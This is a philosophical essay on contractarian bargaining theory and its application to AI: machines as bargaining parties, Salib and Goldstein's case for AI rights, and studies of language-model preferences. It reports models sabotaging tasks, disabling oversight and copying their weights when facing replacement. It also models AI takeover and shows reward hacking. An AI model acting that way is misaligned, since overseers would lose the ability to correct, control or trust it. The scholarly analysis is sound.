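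Nash's rule can't rank the divisions at all. M's gain is 0, so the product of the three gains is 0 for every division, including one in which A and B burn the grain. A utilitarian who added the gains wouldn't have this problem, because adding 0 changes nothing. But Gauthier rejected that approach, partly because it requires comparing different people's utilities and partly because it treats people as passive recipients of goods, with no say in the agreement.

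Nash's theory rules out M from the start because one of its axioms requires each party to end up strictly better off than it would be without an agreement. In his 1992 article *Jules and the Tortist*, Gauthier considers this axiom unproblematic, since anyone can keep the status quo by refusing to agree and has no reason to agree without gaining something. No division of the grain can satisfy the axiom for M. Once A and B stop counting M as a party, both rules work again, and A and B each gain 6.

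M can contribute to the surplus but cannot benefit from a share of it, so it remains in the project as an instrument. Gauthier's limits on claims cover both contributing and receiving. M meets the requirement that a claimant must have helped to create the surplus, but the most it could receive, measured in utility, is nothing. A and B can put grain in a bin with M's name on it, or give M more fuel than it needs, but neither would make M better off. The fuel it does need is a cost of the project, like seed.

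If M had even a faint preference for more grain, its greatest claim would exceed its initial position, its relative concession would be defined, and it would receive 4 of the 12 units under either rule. A and B couldn't object that M cares far less about grain than they do, because both rules avoid comparing the strength of different parties' preferences. M's share therefore jumps from nothing to a third as soon as it has any preference for more grain, and whoever designs M may be able to decide whether it has one.

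### The second seat

Suppose the designer gives M a goal that resources help it achieve, such as mapping the sea bed, and M can trade grain for what it needs. The three parties now gain 4 each, so A ends up with 6, B with 8 and M with 4. Neither farmer would ask for this machine, because each is 2 units worse off than with a machine that has no interests.

But A might want M's goal to be A's own welfare. If A writes that goal, the parties still divide the grain three ways, and M passes its 4 units on to A.

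| | A ends with | B ends with | M keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M has no goal** | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| **M has a goal of its own** | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| **M's goal is A's welfare** | 10 | 8 | 0 |

By writing M's goal, A has in effect secured a second share of the gains. A now gains 8 units in all and B gains 4, although M does the same work as it did without a goal. If B built an equally loyal machine, and the project needed both machines, the four claimants would gain 3 units each. A and B would then return to their earlier totals of 8 and 10, minus whatever they had spent on giving their machines goals.

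This arithmetic assumes that the parties divide the grain among the claimants without considering who ends up with M's share. But Gauthier's bargainers know one another's true preferences, so B would consider it. If M values only A's total, then M gains whatever A gains, and its relative concession always equals A's. The largest of the three concessions is then the larger of A's and B's. Gauthier's rule therefore again gives A and B 6 units each, and including M in the bargain doesn't change the result.

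Under Nash's rule, A gets the benefit of the second seat even when B knows everything. If A gains x units, M also gains x and B gains 12 − x, so the rule selects the x that maximizes x × x × (12 − x), which is 8. A ends up with 10 and B with 8, the same as if M had taken a separate share and given it to A. A contractarian who prefers Nash's rule therefore has a stronger reason to restrict who may bargain.

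### Three ways to close the second seat

Gauthier's non-tuism already excludes M's concern for A, and without that concern M has nothing to claim, so A goes back to 8. But A can get around this by giving M a goal that doesn't mention A's wishes, such as keeping the roof of A's barn in good repair. Gauthier's definition allows such a preference, and if A would otherwise have paid for the repairs, A still benefits from M's share. B's best answer is to count the repaired roof among A's gains, whatever M's motive. Gauthier's rule then limits A's total gain to 6 units again, although A would have to take all of it as roof repairs.

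B could instead insist on counting only owners, so that a machine's contribution can earn a share for its owner but not for the machine. If A owns M, A brings two of the three things the project needs, but this doesn't increase A's share, because A and B can each still claim all 12 units. They gain 6 each. If M belongs to a third person, C, who wants grain, C can also claim a share, and A, B and C gain 4 each.

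However, the restriction needs an account of why the machine belongs to A before the parties agree on any rules. In Gauthier's 1983 lecture, the parties choose moral principles before any social structure exists, and each may bring only their natural assets to the bargain. A's strength and skill are natural assets, but a harvesting machine isn't. The Lockean proviso supplies part of the explanation. A could also transfer M to a devoted cousin, who would claim a third of the surplus as its owner and pass that share to A. People have always been able to add bargainers on their side in this way, but most cousins have needs of their own, and they can't be manufactured as machines can.

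Counting only owners as parties to the bargain may also tempt A to give up control of M. B can bargain with A alone only as long as A can reset M. Suppose A makes M's goal permanent, and M won't work unless it receives a share to spend on A. Gauthier's bargainers don't make threats, because everybody knows that carrying one out would harm the person who made it. Uzan-Milofsky objects that it may be rational to make a threat even if it is irrational to carry it out. A machine that is certain to refuse strengthens this objection, because B can't count on anyone backing down. B may have to give M the share even if B is convinced that the arrangement is a trick.

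A third approach, which Gauthier already takes, is to limit each party's claim to the gains it helps produce. This excludes idle machines, so A can't claim extra grain on behalf of a broken tractor. But it doesn't exclude M, because the project needs M. The problem gets worse if A can divide M's work among ten machines, each doing a step that nobody else can do. A, B and the ten machines are then twelve indispensable claimants, and each gains 1 unit. If all ten machines pass their shares on to A, A ends up with 13 units and B with 5.

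But Gauthier's rule gives equal shares of a divisible good only when every contributor is indispensable, and most machines are replaceable. Suppose A and B could rent a machine just like M for 1 unit. Without M they could still produce a surplus of 11, so M adds only 1 and can claim at most 1. A and B can still claim 12 each. The rule then gives all three the same fraction of their claims, 48 per cent, so A and B gain 5.76 units each and M gains 0.48. If M passes its share on to A, this second share now adds less than half a unit to A's gain. Dividing M into ten replaceable parts wouldn't get A any more, because the parts could claim only 1 unit between them.

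Limiting claims to contribution therefore works well against ordinary machines, but not against a machine that nobody can replace. Tracing benefits to the people who finally receive them is probably the better general answer, at least under Gauthier's rule. It doesn't depend on M's motives or on who owns M, though B must be able to find out where M's share goes.

### Does rationality require equal concessions?

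All of this assumes that equally rational bargainers would make equal concessions. In the original case, Gauthier's rule and Nash's rule each give A and B 6 units apiece because they treat bargainers in the same position alike, an assumption called symmetry. A and B start with different amounts, but each can gain up to 12 units, and whatever one gains the other loses, so their positions are the same if we look only at gains. Equal gains then follow from symmetry as long as the parties waste nothing, whether or not irrelevant alternatives matter.

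Contractarians disagree about whether they may assume symmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Thrasher as a critic and Johanna Thoma as a defender. Thrasher argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint and doesn't follow from rationality. If he is right, then in a theory meant to derive morality from rational self-interest, some of the fairness comes from another source.

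A simple game helps show why one might agree with Thrasher. A and B each write down how much of the 12 units they want. If the two numbers add up to 12 or less, each gets what they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If A expects B to write 8, A does best by writing 4, and if B expects A to write 4, B does best by writing 8, so neither is making a mistake. They could also both write 6, and they don't seem able to work out which of these outcomes to expect just from the fact that they are equally rational.

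Thoma replies that contractarians can derive symmetry without moral assumptions if we are clear about what they are asking. They are asking what rational agents would agree to if they deliberated about how to organise society, which needn't be the same question as how people would play a particular game with fixed rules. Her argument concerns what the bargainers must believe about one another when they reach an agreement. If it succeeds, it supports the impartiality of the bargain, but it doesn't prove that the bargain has a unique solution, because it doesn't show that the bargainers' beliefs could converge on only one division.

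Gauthier changed his mind more than once about how to divide the gains. In *Jules and the Tortist*, he denies that dividing a surplus requires any special kind of rationality beyond each person having good reasons for each choice. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two bargainers take turns making offers, and both lose something by waiting. As the time between offers approaches zero, the result approaches a version of Nash's solution that gives more weight to the more patient bargainer. If A loses twice as much from delay as B does, A gains 4 of the 12 units and B gains 8. Gauthier found this argument compelling on orthodox assumptions, although it didn't support the rule he had long defended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adopted Nash's solution in 1993, and his less formal approach of 2013 is closer to his original rule.

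Rubinstein's model also suggests that Gauthier's rule leaves out differences in how urgently the parties need a deal. If A needs the grain sooner than B does, a real bargainer in B's position would take advantage of that. Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier in effect assumes all the parties need cooperation about equally, and gives them a kind of rationality that already contains the impartiality he wants to derive. This criticism seems right about the 1986 argument. Gauthier's bargainers don't bluff or threaten, and they are so keen to agree that they never get stuck. Real self-interested people might behave this way, but self-interest alone doesn't guarantee it.

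Equal division may also appeal to us for reasons that have little to do with bargaining. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman note that earlier research found widespread egalitarian intuitions, and suggest that people take bargaining power into account when the logic of bargaining drives an interaction. If so, the fact that 6 units each seems obviously fair is weak evidence that rational bargainers would agree to it.

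Even if Thoma is right about symmetry, symmetry can't settle the case of the small barn, where A's possible gain is smaller than B's. Gauthier's rule gives A 4 units and Nash's gives A 6. In 1992 Gauthier admitted that neither Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives nor any of the proposed replacements seems to have much to do with rationality. Before *Morals by Agreement* appeared, Braybrooke (1982), in *Inequalities Not Conceded Yet*, had argued against assuming that any one principle, including the one Gauthier then favoured, is uniquely attractive for determining which bargain people will strike. Theorists are still proposing new principles. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) describes a compromise rule for two Roman consuls who disagree about policy, and a procedure for reaching the compromise. One consul begins by offering the other a set of policies, and a larger set counts as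 a more generous offer.

Contractarians can exclude M without resolving any of these disputes. They need only require that every party gain something from the agreement, and a machine without interests can't gain however the grain is divided. They can therefore be much more confident that M gets nothing than that A and B should get 6 units each. Symmetry doesn't settle the dispute over the second seat either, because it requires equal treatment for parties in the same position, and B denies that A's machine is a party at all.

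## Bargaining with an AI that has goals

The farmers can leave M out of their bargain if it has no goals, or if its owner can reset them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that have goals and that nobody can safely reset. They argue that people would be safer if such systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of AI they write about, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or the capacity to suffer. A system has a goal, in their sense, if its actions tend to bring about some states of the world rather than others. The interests in their argument are therefore goals, and the argument doesn't rely on welfare.

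### What makes an AI a rival

On this account, an AI becomes a strategic rival if its goals conflict with people's, it can reason strategically, and it has moderate power.

Conflicting goals are likely because developers don't write a goal into a modern AI system. They reward behaviour during training, and the system may learn something other than what they meant. In one case, developers rewarded an AI for hitting balloons along the course of a video-game boat race, and it learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same balloons instead of finishing. An AI can also learn the wrong goal from an accurate reward. One that learned to pick up shields in a game full of monsters kept collecting them in a version with no monsters. Conflict could arise even if every AI were perfectly loyal, since two hostile groups of people might each build one.

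An AI that reasons strategically can foresee that its owner will want to switch it off, and can plan around this. People can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals, while a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Between them is a wide range of moderately powerful systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but risk losing everything if they fight.

### The game under present law

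The law treats an AI system as property, so its owner may copy, reprogram or delete it. A company has good reason to reprogram or delete a system whose goals differ even partly from its own, because an AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth less to it than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. But the AI can't achieve a goal after someone has deleted either the goal or the AI. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by doing whatever would permanently stop people from interfering.

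| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **People ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys part of what there is to take, and that attacking is better than being attacked. The result is the farmers' dilemma on a larger scale, so both sides attack and get 1000 when they could have had 3000.

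Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and a fine wouldn't leave it any worse off.

Rights against harm look more promising. Suppose the law forbids people to delete the AI or rewrite its goals, but still lets them make it work for them. If the AI obeys, it gets 1500 and people get 3500. If it attacked them instead, it would get only 1000, so it obeys. People would get 3000 by leaving it alone, so they keep exploiting it, and there is no war.

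This peace is fragile, however. If people became kinder and left the AI alone, it could gain 5000 by attacking them. The peace also depends on the exact numbers. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3999 instead of 5000, which still leaves both sides in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI needs more than 1000 to prefer obedience, which leaves people with less than 2999, but they could have 3000 by leaving it alone. No version of the right can then keep the peace. Whatever such a right gives the AI is also a loss to people, so they will always be tempted to take it back, especially if they expect the AI to be stronger next year, and the AI can foresee this.

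### Peace through trade

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for time on somebody's computers. If nobody can enforce the deal, each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If only one performs, it gets 0 and the other gets 5, so neither performs. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, each side gets 2 when only one cheats, so both do better by performing.

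A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a breach would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to sue. Small contracts are enforceable, and Salib and Goldstein argue that enough of them can make war unattractive. In their model, a successful attack yields 5000 once and ends all trade, while an honest exchange yields 3 and can be repeated, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has 5001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The AI also needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage so that people can't get better terms by threatening to damage it. Salib and Goldstein doubt that it needs a vote, and they would refuse it rights to improve itself, to copy itself freely or to keep its activities private.

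An AI of this kind would be a full party to the bargain, but the terms would be closer to Hobbes's than to Gauthier's. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 per cent from fighting. Neither will accept less, so they bargain over the 20 per cent that war would destroy. If they split it equally, each ends up with half of everything. If the AI had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 64 per cent from a war and people would expect 16. Splitting the other 20 per cent equally would leave the AI with 74 per cent and people with 26. Without something like Gauthier's Lockean proviso to rule out gains from force, people's share shrinks as the AI gets stronger, long before the AI loses interest in trading.

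The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less. Salib and Goldstein also leave it out, and say that including it would in general just mean more rounds. But if each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, even trade that goes on forever is worth only 300 in total, so no number of rounds will reach 5,000. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent a round. That condition is easy to meet if the parties trade thousands of times a day, but very hard if they trade once a month. A small chance in each round that trade will break down has the same effect as discounting.

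The parties also mustn't know when trade will end. The model treats 5000 as an attacker's total payoff, including its earlier earnings from trade. A real attacker would presumably keep those earnings, so only future trade would restrain it, and it would do better to attack once fewer than 1,667 rounds remained. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation depends on open-ended trade.

Even under Salib and Goldstein's assumptions, mutual attack is a stable outcome as well as peace. A side that expects an attack gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too. Cooperation depends on trust, and they think people can help build it by using the law to show the AI what people intend. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak and people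 would visibly be giving something up.

### What people would have to sell

All of this assumes that people have something the AI wants. They could sell it resources they own, but once they had sold them all, they would have to sell their labour, perhaps to a system that does every job better than they do.

Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, following the economist Noah Smith. Alice, a lawyer, bills her clients $1,000 an hour. Betty takes an hour to prepare Alice's tax return and charges $300. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower. In the same way, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers, however good it was at the job, because controlling repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes.

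The argument works only if human workers don't use up the AI's scarcest resource. If the AI is short of computer chips, it can hire people and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for something they need to survive, and Salib and Goldstein admit that it would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. The AI's intelligence doesn't determine whether it will trade. A more capable AI loses more by doing small jobs itself, so it may have even more reason to hire people.

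Comparative advantage shows that a beneficial trade exists, but the argument also needs the AI to prefer trading with people to taking what they have. Alice can't take Betty's house, but an AI that could take people's land and power stations would compare the gains from hiring them with the gains from doing without them, and the gains from hiring might be small. Salib and Goldstein treat this comparison as decisive, and they concede that a high-power AI would have no reason to cooperate. It could win a conflict with almost no losses and would have no use for human help, which would leave people in the position of Hume's weak creatures. If the first AI that people consider for rights is already this powerful, Salib and Goldstein think that granting or refusing it rights would make no difference.

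Rights could also make things worse. A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to become a high-power one. The rights would then have delayed a war from a time when people might have won it to a time when they were certain to lose. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, forbidding the AI to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence. Penalties would have some force because the AI would have property to lose, which is a real advantage over the state of nature. But the duties matter most when the AI is about to stop needing people, which is also when it has the least to fear from breaking them.

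### People are more than one player

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft post on an online forum, argues that the model oversimplifies by treating humanity as a single player with two moves. The post points out that a real AGI would face particular laboratories, companies and governments with different incentives, and would probably emerge in an economy that already depended on AI. It gives payoffs for two degrees of dependence on AI, again listing people's payoffs first.

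| | Moderate dependence | Deep dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **Both attack** | 500, 500 | 500, 500 |
| **Only people attack** | 3000, 0 | 2000, 0 |
| **Only the AI attacks** | 0, 4000 | 0, 3000 |
| **Neither attacks** | 3500, 3500 | 4000, 4000 |

With moderate dependence, the AI still does better by attacking, whatever people do. People would rather leave it alone if it left them alone, but they can see that it won't, so both sides attack. With deep dependence, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the game becomes a stag hunt even though nobody has given the AI any rights. This suggests that mutual dependence could play much of the role that Salib and Goldstein assign to the law. They anticipate something like this objection, and reply that even if the law can't change the payoffs, it can help two wary players settle on the peaceful outcome.

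The point about separate human players seems more damaging. Salib and Goldstein themselves observe that a company gets the benefit of shutting down a disobedient AI, while everybody bears the risk that the AI retaliates. If the company granted the AI rights, it would give up its claim to everything the AI produces, while most of the added safety would go to other people. People would therefore need a bargain among themselves before they could offer one to the AI.

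### Signing a contract

The proposal also needs courts that will treat an AI as a contracting party. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* (Linarelli 2019) argues that English and American contract law is already close to allowing this. Courts decide whether somebody has agreed to a contract by looking at words and conduct, without trying to find out what the person was thinking. The American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party would be held to the usual meaning of his words even if twenty bishops proved that he had meant something else. Linarelli compares this to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a questioner can't reliably tell its answers from a person's. If outward behaviour is enough, a machine that acts as if it understands and agrees could be bound.

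Linarelli has in mind an AI that is itself bound by a contract, which goes beyond the automated contracts already in use. The insurer AXA's Fizzy system, for example, automatically paid passengers whose flights were more than two hours late, but the contract was between AXA and the passenger. Linarelli admits that contract law alone may not be able to decide who counts as a legal person.

An AI without interests could pass this test, since it can say the right words and act on them. It would then be a party in the legal sense but not in Gauthier's. The difference would matter if it broke a contract. When a court orders a company to pay damages, shareholders lose money they want to keep, so they have a reason to make sure the company performs. Taking money from an AI that doesn't want money, or anything money can buy, would compensate the other side but wouldn't give the AI a reason to perform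 next time.

### Do present systems have preferences?

Salib and Goldstein describe future systems. Whether any present system has preferences worth bargaining over is a separate question, and the most ambitious attempt to answer it comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders and used the answers to estimate a utility for every outcome. Each utility has an average, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

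P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal bell curve. If the averages are equal, the chance is a half.

The more capable the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The utilities larger models gave to gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible prizes. This matters for a contractarian because Gauthier uses an agent's attitude to gambles to measure how much it values an outcome. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

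The models' choices fit a ranking fairly well, but these results don't show that a model would give anything up to get what it ranks highly, because it loses nothing by choosing between A and B. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. None of this is evidence of welfare either. GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but a system can rank a sentence about its wellbeing highly without having any wellbeing.

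Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a language model's preferences form a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. One model's choices were circular. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one ranking with random error. In the runaway-car cases, the effective number of rankings was almost five for one model and one for another, although the second model's number for jokes was about three.

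If a model contains several rankings, it is unclear which one a bargainer would be dealing with. A promise the model makes under one ranking might later look like a bad deal under another, even if nobody has changed the model in between.

Part of the case against Mazeika and colleagues is weaker than it looks, though. Chawla and colleagues test whether a model that usually picks A over B and B over C picks A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. A model with a single ranking must pass this test if every option is equally subject to error, but Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome's utility its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only A's utility varies, with a spread of 3. The formula then predicts that the model will pick A over B 63 per cent of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 75 per cent of the time.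 The model fails the test even though it has only one ranking. True cycles, such as the one with the athlete, are much better evidence against a single ranking. The models in the later study were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increases with scale.

Rewording is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to strike a deal. Blumer and Kumar (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had models choose among numbers, baby names and fictional cities. The models showed strong, reproducible preferences, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could alter them radically. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports large shifts in survey answers, and in preferences between cover letters, after changes to the format alone. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value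 Preferences?* (2026), relabelling or reordering the options made more difference than reframing the question. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), each of eight models changed its answers to between two and six of 18 value dilemmas when they were translated into English, although some differences between models remained.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that human moral judgments also shift with the order and wording of the cases, and nobody concludes that people have no preferences. So similar shifts in a model's judgments don't prove that it has none. But they do affect what anyone must offer the model. If the first farmer could halve his neighbour's price by mentioning it second, he wouldn't need to improve his offer.

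*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) comes closer to measuring a price. It tested how much money models would accept in exchange for an inconvenience to their user, and found that switching the prompt from English to another language usually raised the amount, sometimes by up to a hundredfold. One model that accepted between €1 and €10 in English refused anything under €1,000 in Dutch and in Chinese. This is a reason to be careful about letting a model negotiate on someone's behalf. But because the models were bargaining for their users, the result is very little evidence of what a model itself would want in return for its work.

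A better test of whether a system has goals of its own is how it responds when someone tries to change them. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight and copied what appeared to be their own weights to other servers. This seems to be better evidence of having something to bargain for than any answer to a questionnaire. But Salib and Goldstein say one of the studies shows that models do such things when it serves their "in-context objectives", meaning goals that come from the text they are given. Whoever writes the prompt can remove such a goal, so they don't need to bargain with the model over it. This kind of resistance is evidence of a goal, but it doesn't show whether the model has welfare.

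### An offer to something that wants nothing

If the AI in the matrix has no interests, its payoff is 0 in every cell. No move is better for it than any other, so the matrix can't be used to predict whether it will attack, obey or trade. Its conduct depends on its design and on whoever controls it. An offer of computing time leaves its payoff at 0, and so do 1,667 profitable exchanges. But it also has no goal that people could frustrate by switching it off, so it has no reason of its own to fight them, and they don't need to offer it anything in return for peace.

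Salib and Goldstein define goals so broadly that the rescue boat might seem to have one. By their reasoning, a boat that wanted as many rescues as possible would have a reason to guard its power switch. To have no interests, the boat has to steer skilfully towards people in trouble while it is set to do so, and do nothing to protect that setting. The boat's builders can't assume they have achieved this just because they meant to, as the AI that circled in the lagoon shows.

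An AI without interests can still be extremely dangerous if its owner orders it to attack, but people then have to bargain with the owner, as the second farmer does. Giving the AI contract rights would only let the owner sign contracts under another name.

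## How an AI can be bound by a bargain it did not join

The farmers can leave the machine out of their bargain, but they still need it to follow the terms. The second farmer gains nothing from a promise that his field is safe if the machine strips it anyway. A similar problem arises with people, because someone who gained by agreeing to a rule may later gain by breaking it. Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people have reason to keep fair agreements even then. His argument can't show that the machine has such a reason, but it may show that the people who build and use the machine do.

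### Why a party keeps its word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses Hume's example of two farmers who fail to help each other to show what happens when people act in turn. One farmer's corn is ripe today, the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and both would gain if they worked together on both days. But if the second farmer helps today, the first will have no reason to return the favour tomorrow, because his own corn will already be in. The second farmer can work this out, so he doesn't help, and both harvests suffer.

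Hobbes imagined a character, the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answered that nobody who knew this about the Foole would accept him into their society, so he could stay there only through other people's mistakes. Esmaeili (2021) notes in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* that Gauthier began his defence of cooperation from this discussion.

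Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits her most at the time. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when cheating would benefit her more, and pursues her own advantage with everyone else. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their disposition better than by chance, though not with certainty.

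He gives sample values to the four possible outcomes. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 1, two people who cooperate get 2/3 each, two who do not cooperate get 1/3 each, and a cooperator who is cheated gets 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer deceives and exploits a constrained one.

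Everyone can count on the 1/3 that people get without cooperation. A straightforward maximizer gains a further 2/3 if she meets a constrained one and deceives him, which has probability rq. A constrained maximizer gains a further 1/3 if he meets another and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. He loses 1/3 if he meets a straightforward maximizer who deceives him, which has probability (1 − r)q. Their expected payoffs are:

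straightforward: 1/3 + (2/3)rq

constrained: 1/3 + (1/3)rp − (1/3)(1 − r)q

If we subtract 1/3 from each and multiply by 3, we find that constraint pays when rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. That simplifies to rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing both sides by rq gives

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population is constrained, two constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as a cheat is to fool one of them. The ratio must exceed 11 if only a tenth of the population is constrained, and 2 even if nearly everyone is. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. With the two farmers' payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the condition becomes p/q > 1 + 1/(2r), so any ratio above 2 is enough when half the farmers are constrained.

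In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improved this calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argued that even the improved version applies only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. One way to understand this objection is that the formula treats r as a fixed fact about other people. If they are all making the same calculation, r depends on what they decide, so nobody can know it beforehand.

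Constrained maximizers also have to agree about what is fair, since Gauthier asks them to keep only fair agreements. Koons (1994) treats this as a coordination problem. In the small-barn case, Gauthier's rule and Nash's rule divide the grain differently. If A keeps only agreements that satisfy Nash's rule, and B keeps only those that satisfy Gauthier's, they won't cooperate, although each is willing to be fair by his own standard.

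### Hampton's dilemma

The philosopher Jean Hampton raised a more basic difficulty for Hobbes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends to Gauthier. Whatever makes people fight in the state of nature, and so makes a contract necessary, also seems to make the contract useless. If the cause is passions such as greed and fear, people will still have those passions after they make the contract, and will break it. If it is the reasoning that leads both farmers to raid, they will reason the same way about keeping the contract.

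Gauthier answers that people can retrain themselves to be constrained maximizers. Many commentators doubt this. Michael Moehler argues that this answer builds morality into the account of practical reasoning, which a traditional contractarian is not allowed to do. Hampton thought that people who valued one another only for what they could get would probably break their agreements unless they also had some natural inclination to morality.

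MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides Gauthier's argument into two claims. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition, because it gives you the best results you can practically get with others who share it. The second is that once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. The step from the first claim to the second is doubtful. Suppose a psychologist pays a farmer a thousand pounds to take a drug that will make her smash a plate whenever she hears a bell that evening. She has good reason to take the drug, but when the bell rings she already has the money and gains nothing by smashing the plate. Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it, and this case seems to be a counterexample.

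Hume's case has the same gap. By tomorrow the first farmer has already had his neighbour's help, and nothing he does then can change that. Gauthier can reply that the farmer got the help only because he was the sort of person who would return it. That explains why he should be glad to be that sort of person, but an egoist in his place could still ask what he would gain by returning the help.

Gauthier's 2013 account of rationality would close the gap, because keeping the agreement is itself the rational act for agents who claim all the available benefits of cooperation. But the sceptic can then ask why he should be rational in this sense, just as he used to ask why he should be moral.

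### The same calculation for a machine

For an AI without interests, all four outcomes have the same value, k, so a straightforward machine and a constrained machine can both expect k, whatever r, p and q are. The threshold is undefined, because deriving it means dividing by what cooperation adds to the payoff, which is zero here. The machine therefore has no reason to be constrained, but it also has no reason to cheat, so nobody has to worry that it will be tempted.

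The payoffs go to the people the machine works for. If the first farmer's machine cooperates with an honest partner, he gets 2/3, and if it cheats one successfully, he gets 1. He can therefore use the inequality to decide which machine to build, with p and q now depending on how well the neighbours can check it. Suppose that two honest machines recognise each other 90 per cent of the time and a dishonest one fools an honest one 10 per cent of the time. The ratio of p to q is then 9, so the owner does better with an honest machine as long as more than an eighth of the machines around are honest. If dishonest machines succeed 30 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 3, and more than half the machines must be honest for him to do better with an honest one.

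Franssen's objection has less force here, because the argument does fit a single actor among rule-followers, and an owner choosing a machine for a district full of machines that follow their settings is fairly close to that. But the other owners are still choosing too, so r isn't completely fixed.

Hampton's dilemma also looks different when the farmer chooses the disposition and a machine acts on it. The machine has no greed or fear and nothing to gain by reconsidering. However, once his neighbour's machine has brought in his corn, the farmer would do better to reset his own machine so that it stays in the barn the next day. The neighbour therefore has to find out both how the machine behaves and who can change it afterwards.

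The first farmer may have the same reason to give up that power that Gauthier's egoist has to retrain himself. If the farmer leaves the key with someone he and his neighbours trust, or lets the neighbours see every change of settings, they can cooperate with him more safely. Modern AI systems are harder to check because they learn their behaviour in training, so nobody can tell what they will do just by reading their code. The neighbours would have to rely on tests and the machine's record, and both can mislead.

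### Programs that read each other

In 1992 the philosopher Peter Danielson published *Artificial Morality*, an early study of programmed moral players. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, describes how Danielson wrote programs that could recognise one another's strategies before they moved. Each pair met only once. In repeated games, players may cooperate just to protect a profitable relationship, which Danielson regarded as selfishness, not morality.

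The table shows what four kinds of player would get under Gauthier's sample payoffs. Each number is the payoff of the player named at the left of the row.

| | Against: always cooperates | Against: always cheats | Against: conditional cooperator | Against: reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Always cheats** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
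| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

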